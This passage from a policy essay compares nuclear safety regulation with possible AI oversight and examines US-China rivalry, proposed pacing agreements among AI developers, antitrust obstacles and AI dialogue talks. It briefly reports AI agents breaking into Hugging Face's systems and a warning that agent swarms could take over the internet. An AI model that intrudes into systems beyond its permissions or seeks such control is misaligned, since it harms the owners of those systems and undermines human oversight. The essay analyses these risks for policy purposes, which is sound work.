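The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, is the most useful comparison because it combines public ownership with an outside regulator. In 1985 it shut all five of its working reactors over safety problems, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not let the first one restart until 1988. The Atomic Energy Commission would have found it much harder to keep its own weapons plants closed, because it would have lost the plutonium it was supposed to deliver.

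But the TVA could also escape other regulators. Konisky and Teodoro recount how it lost several court and administrative decisions over the Tellico Dam, which threatened an endangered fish, and then got Congress to exempt the dam. They quote the political scientists Wilson and Rachal, who warned in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". An independent overseer's power therefore depends on politicians' willingness to leave its decisions alone.

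Three Mile Island shows that a regulator's legal independence isn't enough. The accident happened four years after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened, and a presidential commission found that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional attitude had survived there. Staff who move from one agency to another can bring their habits with them.

The US Navy's record is harder to explain this way. The navy has run nuclear-powered ships since 1955 and says it has never had a reactor accident, although the NRC doesn't license its reactors. The office that develops the reactors also sets and enforces their safety rules. The navy may have succeeded because this office is independent of the officers who command the ships. Its founder, Admiral Hyman Rickover, ran it for more than 30 years, and his successors serve eight-year terms, so a commander who wants to move faster can't easily replace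 them. A state can apparently oversee itself well, but the navy has had unusually stable leadership and decades of experience with similar reactors.

There is also a little statistical evidence. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of US reactor licensing, found that reactors with longer reviews later had fewer reportable safety events. This is only a correlation, and reviewers may have spent longer on reactors that differed in other ways. In France, where a mostly state-owned company ran the reactors, Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring made managers report more fully but did not make them take more care over safety. The French local committees can ask questions but can't close a reactor, which may explain the difference. His result also means that better oversight can make a safe operator look worse by revealing more of its problems.

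The choice of cases favours the overseer explanation, because commissions investigate disasters, not badly supervised projects that happened to turn out well. The cases are still good evidence about how warnings get lost, because investigators could trace this in detail, but they can't show how much an independent overseer reduces the risk.

### What carries over to AI

The studies of air and water count frequent violations of known limits. A regulator knows how much arsenic is safe to drink, but nobody knows which tests would prove that a new AI model is safe. An overseer of AI would need researchers who can look for unexpected dangers, and it would have to see models during training and before release.

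It would also need a rule for when the evidence is unclear. On the night before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers expected the engineers to prove that the flight was unsafe, so they treated inconclusive data as a reason to go ahead. Evidence about a new AI model will often be inconclusive too, so even an independent overseer will rarely stop anything if researchers first have to prove that the model is dangerous.

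Experience will not quickly show whether public or private AI developers are safer. Suppose each private developer causes a disaster once in 50 years on average, and each public one once in 100. If five developers operate for ten years, the chance of no disaster is 36% if all are private and about 60% if all are public. A decade without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence of which kind of owner was more careful.

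Hausman's results give only modest support for leaving AI to private companies. A reactor owner loses money when a fault shuts the plant, but an AI developer can keep selling a model with a dangerous flaw that customers don't notice. The NRC can also order a reactor to shut down before an accident, while no safety regulator in the United States has the power to halt a frontier training run. The developers that signed the September accord will choose their own auditors, so in independence those auditors will be closer to NASA's safety staff than to the NRC.

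The comparison is weakest on pressure from a foreign rival, because none of these cases had a fully independent regulator, with the power to stop work, overseeing a military programme that leaders were desperate to finish first. The civilian reactors had such a regulator but weren't part of a race with a foreign rival. The weapons plants were, and no such regulator oversaw them. A president who feared losing to China might ignore or abolish an AI safety regulator, as Congress overrode the protections that had blocked the TVA's dam.

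If the US government took over a developer, the choice of department would matter. The Energy Department, which Senator Blackburn's draft would ask to prepare options for nationalization, still oversees safety at its own weapons plants, with the outside board as an adviser. The Commerce Department tests frontier models and restricts access to them, but it also promotes American AI exports. Its conflict is milder than the AEC's because it doesn't build models, but running a developer would remove that difference.

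A government takeover would probably make accidents more likely if it put a developer and its safety overseer under the same official, even if that official cared more about public harm than the former owners did. It could make accidents less likely if Congress gave a separate agency its own budget, access to classified work and the power to stop training. Congress could also give an agency those powers over private developers without the government buying them.

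## How rival governments respond, and who can agree to slow down

A government that can halt a dangerous training run may choose not to if it thinks a rival government would let its own continue. The rival faces the same choice, and the steps each takes to protect itself can frighten the other.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too, and all of them can end up in more danger even if none wanted a war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when a rival can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. For example, neighbours are less worried by a fortress than by a tank because a fortress can't cross the border.

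A frontier model that can find flaws in software gives a rival no reassurance, because its owner can use it to repair its own systems or to break into someone else's. The National Security Agency does both kinds of work, and The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the agency to help with cyber operations against China. It is less clear whether AI makes attacking easier than defending. Defenders can use a model to find flaws first, as Anthropic's partners do with Mythos, but an attacker needs only one flaw that a hospital or power company hasn't repaired.

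### Which acts look like mobilization

China's government can photograph American data centres from space and read about contracts and share sales in the news. It can't easily see what a model does on a classified network or what an official told a developer in private, so it has to guess American intentions from what it can see.

Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 10% chance that the United States is running a crash programme, meaning an all-out state effort to build the most powerful AI first. They then see the US government do one of four things. How much they should change their estimate depends on how much more likely that act is with a crash programme than without one. The percentages are invented.

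| Act | What a rival can see | Chance of the act in a crash programme | Chance otherwise | Belief in a crash programme afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying models for the military | The contract, and sometimes how the military uses the model | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| Taking a small shareholding | The size of the stake, and the terms if the company publishes them | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| Ordering secrecy | That publication or access has stopped, but not why | 90% | 20% | 33% |
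| Starting a national project | Merged companies, reserved chips and guarded sites | 90% | 1% | 91% |

A purchase changes an analyst's estimate little, because armed forces buy useful software in any case. A shareholding is also limited evidence, because governments buy shares to make money or protect jobs. But if a purchase, a shareholding and a secrecy order were independent signs, an analyst who saw all three would reach an estimate of 54%, although none of them alone would raise it above a third.

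The rival doesn't have to be sure it needs a programme before it starts one. If lacking a programme it needed would be four times as bad as running an unnecessary one, it should start once it puts the chance of needing one above 20%. In this example, the secrecy order alone would be enough to justify starting.

Secrecy can alarm a rival government. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that this meant they were working on a bomb, and he was right. If AI researchers stopped publishing because of an order meant only to prevent theft, Chinese scientists might wrongly conclude that they were working on a weapon, and the order would also hide the evidence that could correct them.

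The Cairo Review considers rival governments misreading each other the biggest danger of growing state control. It expects Beijing to see the June order against Anthropic's models as proof that American developers belong to a national-security system, not as a dispute about safety. When the heads of American developers compare AI to nuclear weapons, Chinese officials may take this as a sign of what the US government intends. American analysts often treat China's influence over its developers as effectively nationalization.

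### How China steers developers it does not own

Beijing has less need to take over its developers than Washington does, because it already has many other ways to influence them.

The first is registration. Since August 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required companies to register any generative AI service that they offer to the Chinese public and that could sway public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must test each model on at least 2,000 questions about 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Registration gives officials power over public release, but the rules don't cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

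China's government also sets targets for AI adoption. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets create customers for Chinese developers without requiring any of them to build the world's best model.

Control over computing power affects training more directly. According to The Cairo Review, the agency that supervises China's largest state-owned companies is pushing them to build more computing capacity. The current five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services and a national system for monitoring and distributing them. Officials who distribute scarce chips can favour one developer's training run over another's. Officials also influence whose chips companies use. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology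 companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

Officials also put pressure on individuals. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that they had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

A founder who moves a company out of China may still have to consider Beijing's reaction before selling it to an American buyer. Manus, a developer of AI agents that began in China, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but China's commerce ministry opened a review of the sale.

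The Cairo Review points out that officials can force a developer to cooperate but not to be good at research. Too much steering could drive away the best engineers or leave them writing reports for officials. The essay also says that some American AI developers are deeply involved in military work, but that there is no evidence Chinese developers are. The US government disagrees, at least about DeepSeek. A senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company was supporting China's military and intelligence operations, but did not publish the evidence.

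The known measures mainly direct what Chinese models may say, where people use them and which chips they run on. None sets a deadline for a Chinese developer to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials publicly complain more about American chip controls than about the US government's ties to American AI developers. In October 2022, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said Washington was abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organization for AI cooperation.

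The reaction to new controls in November 2026 was similar. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, said the United States needed to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced. Global Times is a state newspaper, so it was unlikely to quote a scholar who defended the controls.

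Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security once AI is important enough, according to The Cairo Review. This account is second-hand, but the analysts' inference is reasonable. The court rulings in Anthropic's favour are evidence against it, though the company has also lost in court.

### Was the race already between states?

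The rivalry between the United States and China can't have started with public shareholdings. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that in some technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The US government then owned no part of Intel or any frontier developer.

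The chip export controls meet one test of an interstate race, because Washington treated Chinese companies' computing power as part of China's national strength. They don't meet the tests of pace, money and decisions. The controls slow China down, but the Commerce Department neither told OpenAI how fast to train its models nor paid for the training, and the controls reduced American chipmakers' sales.

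The case is stronger on the Chinese side. In May 2024 Beijing started the third phase of its main chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but that year's US export controls gave it a much more urgent reason to pay for one.

Washington has also not acted as if denying chips to China were its top priority. It lets Nvidia sell China the H200, a less advanced chip, and takes a share of the proceeds. President Trump has suggested that China could buy the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. But on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in other countries' data centres. It now requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for companies based in the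 United States. China threatened countermeasures.

American developers have encouraged this rivalry. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. ChinaTalk quotes Dario Amodei as writing, after DeepSeek's releases in early 2025, that export controls had become "even more existentially important". In a later policy paper, Anthropic wrote that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".

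The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race is largely rhetoric. He found little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence, and warned that talk of such a race could help create one and that companies could use such talk to resist regulation. The AI Plus plan fits his view because it is about using AI throughout the economy.

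*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* disputes a different part of the rivalry argument, arguing that China's repression mainly harms people in China and so does not by itself prove that Chinese AI would threaten other countries. This is a fair point, but a government can have good reason to fear a rival's military power whatever it thinks of the rival's political system.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's description was probably right for most frontier training up to 2025. But if enough officials believe there is a race, they may refuse to slow down even if the rival has no crash programme. The events of September 2026 show that this is a real risk.

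### The September calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." According to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*, he changed his position because AI systems were getting better at building more advanced AI and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he also warned that within 6 to 12 months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet.

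His plan had three steps. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that developers would first give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access to their systems. The developers would then agree among themselves on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China and other authoritarian states.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported versions of the idea within hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, arguing that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product.

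Trump refused the next day, telling reporters "We're leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. He said some guardrails were possible, but later dismissed the warnings as "a hoax". His former AI adviser David Sacks wrote that companies worried about their unreleased models should simply slow down and "stop pretending" they need anyone else's permission.

Sacks had a point, since OpenAI had already paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack without waiting for its competitors. But a short pause after an accident sets a company back less than a lasting slowdown that no other company joins. In a July statement, senior employees of several developers had described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Sacks's advice also does nothing to slow a developer that isn't worried.

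Amodei's support for chip controls can be consistent with his call to slow down, because a larger lead over China would leave more time for caution. But Trump cited the lead as a reason to keep going, and the Chinese government may not see a slowdown that depends on keeping China behind as restraint.

### Why competitors can't simply agree

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges condemn the most obvious violations, such as price-fixing, without considering the companies' reasons. For other agreements, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a pacing agreement could count as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

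Developers that agree to slow down may break competition law even if their intentions are good. American engineers once agreed not to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence because the law does not let competitors argue that competition itself is dangerous.

Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning applies to AI. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers chose the wrong words and could have proposed joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. By his reasoning, a pause that begins when a model fails an agreed test would be easier to defend than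 a general promise to develop more slowly.

Joint safety standards can also do harm. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they had worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could similarly turn a shared minimum into a limit on how much safety anyone offers.

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI's new name), claiming that the companies' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs don't object to any company slowing down by itself, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Even a weak claim can discourage cooperation, as Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

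Existing antitrust exemptions are limited. Under a law on cooperative research, companies that register a joint project risk lower damages, but Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. The Defense Production Act offers a broader option. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the covid pandemic to let competitors coordinate medical supplies.

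Trump would have to want such an agreement, and his administration has been hostile. The developers asked Congress and regulators for an exemption, and Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports the administration's response. Sacks called the request a pretext for building a cartel. The suspicion is reasonable, since established developers would gain if an agreement also held back newcomers. An official who shared it could approve only a narrow agreement, with outside evaluators deciding when a pause starts and ends.

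### What governments can check

Governments can bind companies that would never sign a voluntary agreement, and they can inspect each other. They have also temporarily stopped a weapons race before. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in late 1958, although governments ran all three programmes. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

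In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. An AI treaty would probably also have to start with what inspectors can find, such as large data centres and the chips in them.

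That limit would weaken with time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 80,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in two years, and a site of that size would be much easier to hide. Governments would have to lower the limit regularly or find ways to inspect the research itself.

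### The US-China dialogue

Two weeks after Amodei's essay, Xi Jinping ended a state visit to the United States with an agreement on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two countries would hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The channel could matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu as saying that the channel's value depends on whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end.

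Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first promise covers a single drone choosing a target, but the second may not.

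The understanding is also hard to rely on. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it was not in any written statement released after the talks. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing. In the Chinese account of the more recent meeting, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

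Nothing the leaders announced in Shenzhen limits how fast anyone trains models. Bessent said the competition was a separate matter and that the United States "must stay ahead". Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*).

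Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. But he also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to talk to China. If so, a Chinese breakthrough could end the talks when both sides most needed them.

### When a state makes slowing down easier

State involvement helps most when a government has authority over every domestic developer but doesn't depend on any of them. It can then impose a common pause, which removes both the antitrust problem and the fear of losing to a domestic competitor. It can also make a rival government a promise that covers the whole country, which no company can do.

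Slowing down becomes harder once the government itself has something to lose. A military that relies on a developer's next model will object to a delay, and so may officials who have called the developer a national champion. Secrecy is another obstacle, because a rival can't verify a pause in a programme it isn't allowed to see.

A treaty to pause AI training would need someone in each government who can order all the country's developers to stop. The Chinese government could probably do this through its existing influence over companies, chips and staff. The US government has no clear legal power to halt a training run, so a president who wanted to match a Chinese pause might first have to ask Congress for that power.
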